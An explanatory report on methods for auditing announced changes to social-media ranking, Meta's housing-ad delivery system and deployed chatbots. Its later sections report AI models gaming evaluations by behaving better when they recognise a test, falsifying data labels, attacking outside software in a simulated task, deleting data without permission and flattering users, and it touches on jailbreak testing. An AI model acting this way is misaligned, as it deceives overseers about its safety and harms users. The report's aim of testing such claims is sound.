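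During the experiment, however, Facebook made 63 temporary changes to its ranking, which it called "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud around the presidential election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect of these changes in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, using a separate dataset that Meta, Facebook's owner, had given researchers. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower from election day, 3 November 2020, to 8 March 2021.

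The public does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes began or what each one did. The election could also have affected which news people viewed. Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election misinformation might have affected their estimate, and that they defined an untrustworthy source differently from the experiment. They rated news outlets, while Guess and co-authors counted posts from users with two or more reports against them.

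A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could matter. They overlapped with 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Suppose the chronological feed had 100 units of untrustworthy content throughout, so that the algorithmic feed averaged 59.1. If the emergency changes cut the usual amount x by 24% on those 51 days, then

(40x + 51 × 0.76x) / 91 = 59.1

and x is about 68. The normal algorithm would then have shown 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. This assumes that the 24% figure applies to the experiment's participants and that the emergency changes did not affect the chronological feed.

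Guess and co-authors replied that their results compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that their main conclusions still stood. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they accepted that readers should not apply the results to algorithms used at other times. They also pointed out that they had warned in their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. But *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* criticizes the original papers from Meta's research collaborations because none of them explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures.

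Because of random assignment, the two groups differed only in the feed they received. But the control group received a mixture of the normal and emergency algorithms, so the experiment could not show how the normal algorithm compares with a chronological feed, however many people took part.

Michael Wagner, an independent observer of the original project, said Facebook had publicly acknowledged changing its algorithm, but the researchers had not discussed this widely. Meta said it had been open about the changes. Bagchi and colleagues argue that researchers register their experiments in advance but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, so a company could improve how it ranks content while it knows outsiders are studying it. An AI company could similarly update a chatbot halfway through an outside trial.

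### Ranking changes in Facebook's public record

Facebook has announced other changes to its ranking, which give researchers known dates to test. In January 2018 it began to favour posts that led to conversations between users. Zaman, Couto and Garimella examined this change and two others in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026). They obtained lists of the public pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed, randomly sampled a tenth of these and collected the posts published there between 2012 and 2023. They then trained a statistical model on the years before each change and compared its forecast with what happened next.

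After the 2018 change, the political share of posts published by pages and groups was 15.5% higher than forecast in the first year and 22.1% higher over four years. The number of political posts barely changed. Zaman and colleagues conclude that Facebook had filtered out non-political posts and made users' feeds more political. But they counted all published posts, including any that Facebook demoted, so their data cannot show what share of users' feeds was political. A likelier explanation for the figures is that pages published fewer non-political posts, perhaps because those posts no longer reached enough people.

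The long periods after each change also make its effect harder to isolate. The four years after January 2018 include a presidential election, a pandemic and Facebook's 2021 decision to show less political content. Zaman and colleagues found that the political share was 9.1% above the forecast four years after a change in June 2016, but more than half of that period came after the 2018 change. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) describes breaks in news engagement that coincide with algorithm changes, but concludes that the data cannot show whether the algorithm caused them.

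### Suspected boosts on X

Researchers have used similar methods to test suspicions that X favours its owner, Elon Musk. In February 2023, a post by Musk about the Super Bowl attracted less attention than one by President Joe Biden, and Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers boost his posts. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) describes an abnormal rise in views of Musk's posts from 13 to 16 February, with no such rise for Biden's. People interacted with Musk's posts more in total, but the chance that a given view led to an interaction did not increase. One would expect this if X had simply shown the posts to more people, which would match the reports about the engineers.

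The next suspected boost is harder to interpret. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared Musk's posts with those of other prominent political accounts from January to October 2024. Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, explains that they found the date of the change from the engagement data instead of starting from an announced date. Their method added up deviations from the historical average to detect a sudden rise in engagement, and it identified 13 July. They then compared the increases after that date.

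| Measure | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's growth relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

The last column is the ratio of the growth factors minus 1, so for views it is 2.38/1.57 − 1. Musk's relative gain was larger for views than for retweets or likes. This fits a boost that showed his posts to people less inclined to react, but it would also fit an increase in curious visitors.

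Such a wave is plausible because a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump on 13 July and Musk endorsed Trump shortly afterwards. The comparison accounts help adjust for the increased interest in politics after the shooting, but not for the interest in Musk's endorsement. A researcher who searches for the largest break in a series is also likely to find one on a day of major news.

The evidence of a wider political bias was weaker. Iyer reports that Graham and Andrejevic also compared five Republican accounts with five Democratic ones. Views rose more for the Republican accounts after mid-July, but retweets did not differ significantly between the parties. X had restricted researchers' access to data, so the team could not be sure it had every post. Joe Bak-Coleman, an outside researcher who read the study, said it was hard to tell whether the pattern was intentional or a quirk of the algorithm.

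X's published scoring rule could support a better test. After X cut the weight of replies in August 2026, posts that attract many replies and few likes should have lost views compared with posts that attract mostly likes. Researchers could predict this before looking at the data, and most news events would not produce the same pattern. The researchers would still have to assume that X was running the code it had published, and allow for users who read the code and stopped asking for replies.

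### The few public traces of chatbots

Language models are much harder to study this way because most conversations are private, and no public counter records how often a chatbot flatters someone or refuses a request. Outsiders have to use indirect evidence, such as complaints on social media, conversations users publish, and articles or posts people write with a chatbot's help.

The number of complaints depends on public attention as well as on the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day, and an update cuts the share that are flattering from 10% to 5%. Before the update, one in 10,000 flattering answers leads to a public complaint, or 10 complaints a day. If publicity about the update raises this rate to three in 10,000, there will be 15 complaints a day, even though the chatbot gives half as many flattering answers.

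Published conversations, such as those in ShareGPT and WildChat, have the gaps described earlier. A chatbot that replies publicly on a social network leaves a more complete record, but people may ask it different questions in public than in private, and the company may give it different instructions there.

Researchers can also track words that a chatbot overuses in published writing. If one of these words becomes less common after an update, the model may have changed, but writers may also have started to edit the word out or switched to another chatbot. Articles can take months to appear, which makes any change hard to date. This evidence is especially weak for safety behaviour, since a user whose request is refused usually has nothing to publish. A sudden cluster of similar complaints can still give testers a date to investigate, but they have to question the chatbot themselves.

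## Paired adverts and Meta's legal settlement

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an advert, and the platform's delivery system determines which of those people see it. In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination lawsuit by agreeing to change how this system delivers housing adverts in the United States. Because the settlement defined the change numerically and advertisers can run adverts with or without the new system, researchers could measure its effect directly instead of inferring it from a trend.

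### The 2019 settlement

Facebook had already settled a similar case with the National Fair Housing Alliance in 2019. It stopped offering housing advertisers targeting options that describe or relate to race, sex or other legally protected characteristics. It also replaced Lookalike Audience, a tool that finds users who resemble a group such as the advertiser's existing customers. The replacement, Special Ad Audience, was supposed to find similar users without relying on protected characteristics.

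*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sapiezynski and co-authors audited both tools and found that the demographic bias persisted. Removing a characteristic may have little effect if other data can stand in for it. Suppose a group has equal numbers of women and men, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men follow a certain page. A program that selects the page's followers will choose four women for every man without any data on sex.

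Facebook could therefore keep a promise about what data the tool used without making its results fair. Similarly, an AI company could remove fawning text from its training documents, as it had announced, and still end up with a model that flatters users.

### The metric in the 2022 settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and filed the settlement at the same time. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed (Reuters, 2022). The *Settlement Agreement* (Department of Justice, 2022) required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing adverts and to build a Variance Reduction System. The system would bring the makeup of the audience that sees a housing advert, by sex and estimated race, closer to that of the eligible audience.

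The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting options and has seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. The metric counts impressions, or the number of times adverts appear on users' screens. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the advert impressions that the eligible audience received in those 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of the particular housing advert. The variance is then

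Variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

with the sum taken over men and women for sex, and over African American, Hispanic, white and other users for race. Despite its name, this is not the variance of ordinary statistics. It is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two sets of ratios to match. If the eligible ratios are 50% men and 50% women, and the advert's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is

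½ (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1

so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men.

This baseline gives more weight to people who use the platforms more. If 100 eligible men each saw 200 adverts in the last month and 100 eligible women each saw 300, the eligible ratios are 40% for men and 60% for women. A housing advert that had 60% of its impressions among women would then have a variance of zero.

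In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on what share of adverts had to stay within certain limits. For example, by the end of 2023 the race variance had to be 10% or less for at least 81% of housing adverts with more than 1,000 impressions. The interim targets were 72.2% in April and 76.1% in August. YouTube's promise to recommend fewer borderline videos had included no such target, public definition or deadline.

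### How the system changes an advert's audience

Whenever Meta has a chance to show someone an advert, it holds an auction among the adverts aimed at that person. Imana and colleagues give the rule for choosing the winner:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Advertisers generally set only a budget, and Meta decides how much to bid for each user.

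Once enough people have seen a housing advert, the new system begins to measure the advert's variance and adjusts its bids to reduce that variance. Suppose an advert has reached too few men. For one man, the bid is $2, the estimated action rate is 5% and the quality score is 0.02, so the total value is 0.12 and the advert loses to a rival with 0.13. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total value rises to 0.14 and the advert wins.

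The component that decides whether to raise or lower a bid uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the advert's variance, but it does not receive the user's sex or race. For that measurement, Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. Austin (2023), then Meta's vice president of civil rights, writes in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Meta also adds random noise to protect privacy.

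Meta trained this component to reduce variance, so the settlement gave part of the delivery system a new objective. But the model that predicts clicks could keep its old objective. The new component corrects that model's results, much as YouTube's borderline classifier corrects those of its ranking models.

### What the official reviewer checked

The settlement required an independent reviewer to verify Meta's compliance every four months. Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent, and paid it. Guidehouse had issued five reports by the end of 2024, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

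The fifth, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), covers May to August 2024. For each housing advert with at least 300 impressions, Meta supplied the number of eligible and actual impressions by group. Guidehouse recalculated each advert's variance and the share of adverts within each limit, and its results matched Meta's to one decimal place. Among adverts with more than 1,000 impressions, 85.5% had a race variance of 10% or less, above the target of 81%.

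Guidehouse also tested Meta's calculation on invented data, with 10 million users and 10,000 adverts. The results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before it assigned someone to a racial group. Meta used a threshold of 50%, which Guidehouse considered reasonable because it is common practice. Guidehouse then recalculated the real results as if every advert with a very small sample or inconsistent records had broken the limits, and Meta still met all its targets.

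These checks could reveal a mistake in Meta's calculation, but not an error in the impression counts that Meta supplied. Suppose half of an advert's eligible audience are women and 60% of its impressions went to women, but Meta's records show 50%. Meta and Guidehouse would both calculate a variance of zero. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test adverts, so it could do little to check Meta's counts independently. Guidehouse also received no information about costs.

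The results also don't show how much difference the new system made. Guidehouse reports that 95.1% of the larger adverts had a sex variance of 10% or less, but many of them might have met this limit without the system.

### The same advert with and without the system

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running each advert twice, once with it and once without. Their test needed only the access to Meta that any advertiser has, unlike the audits that EU law requires of large platforms. In earlier work, three of the four researchers had instead run adverts for different jobs or colleges to the same audience at the same time, to see whether Meta showed them to different groups.

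Advertisers have to tell Meta whether an advert is for housing, employment or credit, and the company's public statements imply that the housing label turns the new system on. Because leaving the label off a real housing advert would break Meta's rules, the researchers used other adverts and labelled one copy of each as housing. One advert was for a hair product, which they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women, and another was for golf, which they expected it to show mostly to white men. The other four were for two universities, insurance and a financial product.

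Meta does not report the race of the people who see an advert, so the team built audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which include race. Each audience list had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. For the tests of race, the team took Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others. The team could then tell viewers' race from Meta's report of where they saw the advert.

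Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20. With six adverts, three audience samples and separate tests for sex and race, there were 36 pairs, or 72 copies, so the whole comparison would have cost about $1,440.

In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. With the system, it was below 5% in 15 of those pairs. The adverts received about 1,500 impressions each, so if the impressions were independent, chance would usually change a group's share by less than three percentage points. For sex, the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system, so the system may have contributed little to Meta's high compliance figures for sex.

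The system also made adverts less efficient. The mean number of different people who saw an advert fell by 9.82%, and the mean cost per person reached rose by 12.02%. These figures are largely the same finding, because reaching 9.82% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 10.9%.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

This experiment is much better evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison, but the two copies in each pair differed in more than the label. Imana and colleagues kept the copies from bidding against each other by showing them to different samples of voters, so the copies may have faced different competition from other advertisers. The researchers reduced this problem by repeating each test on three samples.

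The researchers also had to estimate the eligible ratios, since only Meta knows how many adverts each group saw in the previous month. They used the average delivery ratios of the adverts that ran with the system, which were 42% Black and 58% white. This is partly circular, because it assumes that the system works and then measures how close its adverts come to their own average. When the researchers uploaded their voter lists, Meta matched more of the white voters to accounts, and the matched audiences were about 43% Black. This gives the estimate some separate support, but the figure does not allow for differences in how many adverts each group sees.

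The estimate matters most for employment and credit adverts. Meta was not legally required to extend the system to these, but Austin announced in October 2023 that Meta had done so in the United States. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product advert with each label on three audience samples. The table shows the Black share of the advert's impressions and what the variance would be with two eligible ratios, first the researchers' estimate and then the even split in the lists they uploaded.

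| Label | Black share of impressions | Variance if the eligible ratio is 42% | Variance if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2% | 6–7% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18% | 5–10% |
| None | 60–65% | 18–23% | 10–15% |

With the researchers' estimated ratio, the variance of the employment and credit adverts stayed above the 10% limit for housing, but with an even split it would have met the limit. With either ratio, the housing label changed the audience far more than the employment and credit labels did. Meta had set no public targets for employment and credit, so it may have used the same system with looser limits. If so, its announcement could be literally true even though the system did much less than readers would expect. The researchers tested only one advert in this way, so other employment and credit adverts might show a larger effect.

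Targeting restrictions are unlikely to explain the fall in variance for housing. A housing label limits how advertisers can target people, which might have changed the audience independently of the new system. But the researchers used the same targeting for both copies, and employment and credit labels had much less effect despite bringing similar restrictions.

### What an advert can do within the limits

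A public metric lets outsiders check a company's promise, but the company may meet the metric without achieving its purpose. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If men and women each make up half the eligible audience, the variance is zero because both groups receive the same number of impressions, even though 100 times as many men saw the advert.

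The metric also measures sex and race separately. Ebadolahi (2025) criticises the system in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* for ignoring discrimination against people with a particular combination of characteristics. Suppose an eligible audience has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, who all see adverts equally often. If Meta showed an advert only to Black women and white men, in equal numbers, the metric would find no variance by sex or race, even though no Black men or white women saw the advert.

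A third weakness is that the targets are based on the number of adverts rather than the number of people who see them. An advert with a million impressions counts the same as one with just over a thousand, so Meta could meet the 81% target while leaving the largest 19% of adverts unchanged. Imana and colleagues examined almost 33,000 political adverts on Meta's platforms and found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. Housing adverts may have a different distribution, and the study did not show that Meta had favoured small adverts. Guidehouse could check whether the adverts that exceed the limits are unusually large.

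Meta could also reduce the variance by showing an advert to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people in the other. For example, an advert that reaches 600 women and 400 men would have an equal audience if Meta showed it to only 400 women. In four of the six pairs with the hair-product advert, both groups the researchers compared saw the advert less with the system on.

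This loss was avoidable. In another experiment, Imana and colleagues divided the $20 budget equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most comparisons, these campaigns reached more people in each group than Meta's system did for the same money. Ordinary advertisers usually don't know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to divide the budget for them.

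### After the settlement

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. If it ended on schedule, Meta would be free to loosen the limits or turn the system off, unless another law or agreement prevented it. In a separate case, a court in Washington, D.C. allowed a lawsuit over Meta's delivery of for-profit college adverts to proceed in July 2025, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *D.C. Court Allows ERC's Lawsuit Against Meta Over Algorithmic Bias to Proceed* (2025).

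Outsiders can investigate what Meta did next without another Guidehouse report. As long as advertisers can still choose the housing label, researchers can repeat the paired test and compare the results with the data that Imana and colleagues published. If the audience for the hair-product advert were 60% to 65% Black both with and without the housing label, Meta would probably have stopped using the system or greatly weakened it. If the Black share of the audience were still close to 43% only with the label, the system would probably still be running.

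### Whether a language-model provider could offer the same test

A provider could publish a similar metric for a chatbot. OpenAI could do so for the Model Spec's rule against taking sides to please the user. Suppose testers ask whether a new tax is a good idea, sometimes as an apparent supporter and sometimes as an apparent opponent. The chatbot favours the tax in 70% of its answers to supporters and 40% of its answers to opponents, and opposes it in the rest. Meta's formula gives a gap of

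½ (|0.7 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.6|) = 0.3

OpenAI could promise to keep this gap below 0.1 for at least 90% of the topics on a public list. It would also need to say how it counts refusals, since a chatbot could eliminate the gap on taxes by refusing every question about them. That would treat users equally but give all of them less, as when an advert reaches fewer people in every group.

A way to turn the change on and off would be harder to offer. Meta's system adjusts bids during each auction, so Meta can use it for one advert and not for the next. A chatbot company could do the same with a system prompt, a safety classifier or a routing rule by adding a setting to its API. But training on a new target changes the model's weights, so the company cannot switch the effect off for a single conversation.

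The company could instead let testers use the old and new snapshots side by side. This would show whether behaviour had changed, but the change might be due to differences in training documents, size or general ability. To isolate the effect of a new reward, the company would have to train two models from the same starting point and change only the reward. Even then, outsiders would have to trust the company's account of the training.

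They would also have to trust that the company had not made the old version worse to exaggerate the improvement. Meta had little opportunity to do this, because most adverts run without the housing label and the researchers' adverts looked like any others. A chatbot company could offer similar assurance by continuing to sell the old model to regular customers, who would notice if it got worse.

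## Scripted conversations with deployed chatbots

A tester can run a sock-puppet audit of a chatbot by using messages instead of a viewing history. Before an announced change, the tester writes a set of prompts, sends each one to the chatbot several times and saves the answers. After the change, the tester does the same with the same prompts. A grading program or human graders score both sets of answers, for example as safe or unsafe.

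Chatbots are in some ways easier to test than recommenders. YouTube's recommendations vary with the supply of uploaded videos. A chatbot that isn't searching the web writes its own answers, and a tester can send it exactly the same prompt a year later, without having to build up a viewing history. If the company still offers the old snapshot, the tester can question both versions within the same hour, which nobody outside YouTube could do with its recommender in 2019.

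### Chance, long conversations and graders

A chatbot usually draws its answers at random, so two runs of the same script will differ even if nothing has changed. Suppose each of 100 prompts has a 30% chance of an unsafe answer, and the tester asks each one once. Two runs on an unchanged model would differ by eight or more unsafe answers over a fifth of the time, so a fall from 30 to 22 would be weak evidence of improvement. If the tester asks every prompt ten times, two runs on an unchanged model would typically differ by only about two percentage points, and a fall from 30% to 22% would be convincing. Repeating the prompts makes the result more precise only for those 100 prompts, so a claim about other questions needs more prompts.

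Fixed prompts work well for single questions. In a longer conversation, what a user writes next depends on the chatbot's last answer, so testers often have another language model play the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes automated attackers that read each answer and adjust their strategy over several turns. A simulated user is more realistic than a fixed script, but no two conversations are the same, and replacing the model that plays the user changes the test.

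Another option is to fix the conversation up to the last message and compare only the final turn. OpenAI did this with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, having both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue each conversation. Both models faced the same situation, but they might not have reached it by themselves, because other models had written the earlier answers.

Memory creates a similar trade-off. A tester who opens a new account for every conversation keeps the runs comparable but can't test protections that depend on a user's history, such as ChatGPT's safety summaries.

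Large tests also need automated graders, usually language models, and a change of grader can look like a change in the chatbot. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores across its system cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change over time. An outside tester can avoid this problem by saving every answer and later grading the old and new answers together, in mixed order and without version labels. People still need to check a sample, because a grader that looks for a helpline number, for instance, would give higher scores to an update that adds the number to every answer but leaves the dangerous advice in place.

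Mistakes in the set-up can also affect scores. OpenAI misconfigured HealthBench, a test of health conversations, when it tested GPT-6 Astra, and corrected the published scores 19 days after the release.

### A flattering update that lasted three days

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 28 April OpenAI began returning users to an earlier version.

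A tester who ran a script on one random day each month would have had about a one in ten chance of catching the update before the withdrawal began. Daily tests would have provided unusually good evidence, because OpenAI made a change and then reversed it. Suppose 20% of answers were flattering on 24 April, 45% on 27 April and 20% again in May. An error by the tester might explain one of these shifts, but is unlikely to explain two in opposite directions that match the company's dates. If OpenAI restored the earlier version, the May answers should also resemble those from 24 April in other ways, such as length and tone.

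Beyond the withdrawal, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to refine both its "core training techniques and system prompts" to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to build more guardrails for honesty. These promises are harder to check separately, because if the flattering share had fallen to 10% by the autumn, either the training or the system prompt could have caused the whole improvement.

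### Mental-health answers before and after October 2025

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 had reduced the rate of undesired answers in conversations about mental health. OpenAI had begun with psychosis and mania because these emergencies are relatively common and have intense symptoms. It also published test results for the versions of 15 August and 3 October. The table shows the share of acceptable answers OpenAI reported in five of its 13 categories.

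| Category | 15 August | 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

In the mental-health category, undesired answers fell from 72.7% to 7.4%. OpenAI did not have its tests for mental health and emotional reliance when it launched the August version, so it ran them on that version later. In the other 11 categories, the average gain was only about five percentage points. The large gains may show that the update improved the answers OpenAI meant it to improve. They may also have arisen partly because OpenAI designed both the update and the tests around the same idea of a good answer.

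The choice of test cases can also exaggerate an improvement. In the later GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI explains that it built this type of test around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. Suppose two versions of a model each give bad answers to 200 of 1,000 prompts, independently of each other. On a test made up of the old version's 200 failures, the old version scores 0% and the new one about 80%, although they are equally safe overall. OpenAI says that scores on this type of test do not represent error rates in ordinary use.

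On 14 October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that GPT-5 gave significantly more harmful answers than GPT-4o, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). The group blamed "safe completion", OpenAI's method of training a model to give as much help as it safely can instead of simply refusing. It urged European regulators to intervene.

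The two findings are compatible because they have different baselines. If, for example, 40% of GPT-4o's answers to the group's prompts were harmful, compared with 50% for the August version of GPT-5 and 20% for the October version, GPT-5 would have been worse than GPT-4o at launch and much better after the update. The group published only 11 days after the date of the October version, so it could easily have tested the August one. Its explanation is less certain than its comparison, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides safe completion, and comparing answers can't show which difference made GPT-5's more harmful.

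The OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025), a 30 November entry in its record of AI incidents, describes a British study in which the chatbot missed signs of danger, affirmed delusions and encouraged risky behaviour. OpenAI had claimed only that unsafe answers to such users had become less common, so these failures do not refute its claim. To test it, the researchers would have needed to run the same conversations with the August version.

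### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced on 14 October 2026 that it had strengthened its election safeguards before the American midterm elections. An outsider could test such a claim by asking a chatbot how to vote before and after the change. If a quarter of the answers were wrong or outdated at first and the new safeguards halved that rate, the tester would need about 150 independent answers in each round for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

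If a tester uses only the API, the company could object that some of its app's safeguards were inactive. The tester can prevent this dispute by sending every prompt through both the app and the API on the same day and publishing the two sets of results separately.

Fixed prompts are meant to remove external changes from the test, but election questions also bring some of them back. Registration deadlines pass, officials move polling places and chatbots search web pages that change every day. An answer that was right in September may be wrong in October, so the tester has to update the list of correct answers before each round.

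The company can also change the form of its answers. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* describes a study of ChatGPT and Google AI. The study's preliminary round, in September and October 2025, collected 497 answers to voters' questions in six states. Around 2 February 2026, Google AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links. The change was uneven, and apparently more common for questions about elections than for other topics.

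A change like this can reduce the number of false statements without making written answers more accurate. Suppose Google AI gave 100 written answers before the change, 20 wrong. If it then gave 60 lists of links and 40 written answers, eight wrong, the error rate would fall from 20% to 8% of all questions but stay at 20% of written answers. A tester therefore has to decide in advance how to count a list of links, just as a tester of safety behaviour has to decide how to count a refusal. The researchers also counted how often answers in either format directed voters to their state's official election website. States United Democracy Center found that the two services did so less than half the time, despite improvements.

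When the testers asked Google AI why its output had changed, it gave two reasons: to improve accuracy and to make AI search more profitable. Neither answer is good evidence of Google's motives, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any information about the company's decision.

The choice of questions matters as much as the grading. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, but in only about 0.01% did people ask for advice on whom or what to vote for. They more often asked where candidates stood on an issue. A script that repeatedly asks Claude to choose a candidate could reveal political bias, but it would show little about the answers most voters receive. The language of the questions also matters. ISD's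 *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) examines gaps between languages in chatbots' election answers. A company could improve its chatbot's answers in English without changing those in Spanish.

### Models that recognise a test

A scripted test measures ordinary behaviour only if the model treats the script like an ordinary conversation. A model shows evaluation awareness when it gives signs of recognising a test. OpenAI uses a broader term, metagaming, for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It says metagaming is harmless in itself but is a prerequisite for evading safeguards that depend on monitoring or training. A language model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them.

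Suppose a model gives harmful answers at a rate q in ordinary use, recognises a share a of the test prompts and always behaves well when it does. The tester will measure

measured rate = (1 − a) × q

If q stays at 10% while a rises from 20% to 60%, the measured rate falls from 8% to 4%. The company would appear to have halved the problem, although users would see no improvement.

OpenAI's September 2026 claim that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard this problem is to rule out. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had three days to examine a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra. In one simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Chance could not plausibly explain a difference this large.

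However, Apollo could also read GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Across Apollo's tests, the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at high effort. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

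The awareness that GPT-6 Astra expressed can't account for all of the difference in falsified labels. If it had recognised this task 41.1% of the time, behaved perfectly in those runs and otherwise acted like GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have falsified labels in about 21% of runs. Evaluation awareness alone could produce a rate of 0.17% only if the model recognised the task in more than 99% of runs, mostly without mentioning it. This is hard to rule out, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as already highly aware of evaluations, "including silently".

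Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra hard cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment with apparent internet access. The model attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only because it thought the environment was simulated, the test would overstate the danger. The institute could not yet tell how much this reasoning influenced the model's actions.

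Testers can make a model less likely to recognise a test by using material from real conversations. In OpenAI's comparison on 54,218 coding tasks, monitoring software flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious misbehaviour meant actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. GPT-6 Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, far less than in Apollo's tests but more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

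This is better evidence of an improvement than Apollo's result, although OpenAI ran the comparison itself, using its own staff's tasks. The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the real continuation from a pair, that model chose GPT-6 Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. Outsiders could do something similar with prompts from donated chat histories.

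After releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expanded the discussion of limitations in the model's system card and added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's November 2026 system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. He infers that later versions will always be aware that they are being evaluated unless OpenAI changes course, but a comparison of two models is not enough to support that conclusion.

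Most outside testers can't measure how much a model expresses awareness of being tested. Even Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it used the older GPT-5.5 for comparison. A tester who sees only answers can write each request in two styles, one like a typical safety test and one like a real user's message. If the model behaves much better in the first style, it may be recognising tests. If it behaves the same in both, it may be recognising both as tests, or neither.

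### Prompts the developer has already seen

A model can also pass a test because its developer trained it on the same prompts or very similar ones, even if it has not improved elsewhere. Researchers call this overfitting to the test. It can happen by accident when a developer collects large amounts of text from the web and picks up a public test, a problem known as contamination.

OpenAI encountered this problem with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built an internal version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. GPT-6 Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version, so the improvement was probably real even if the perfect score exaggerated the model's ability.

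The same approach works for safety tests. OpenAI tests its models against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It generated half the prompts in its fixed tests with an attacking program it had not used to produce training data. GPT-6 Astra had high refusal rates on these tests and did better than earlier models against multi-turn attackers that differed considerably from those in its training. This is evidence that the model learned more than a list of known attacks. But OpenAI chose all the attackers, and outsiders may think of approaches that none of these attackers tried.

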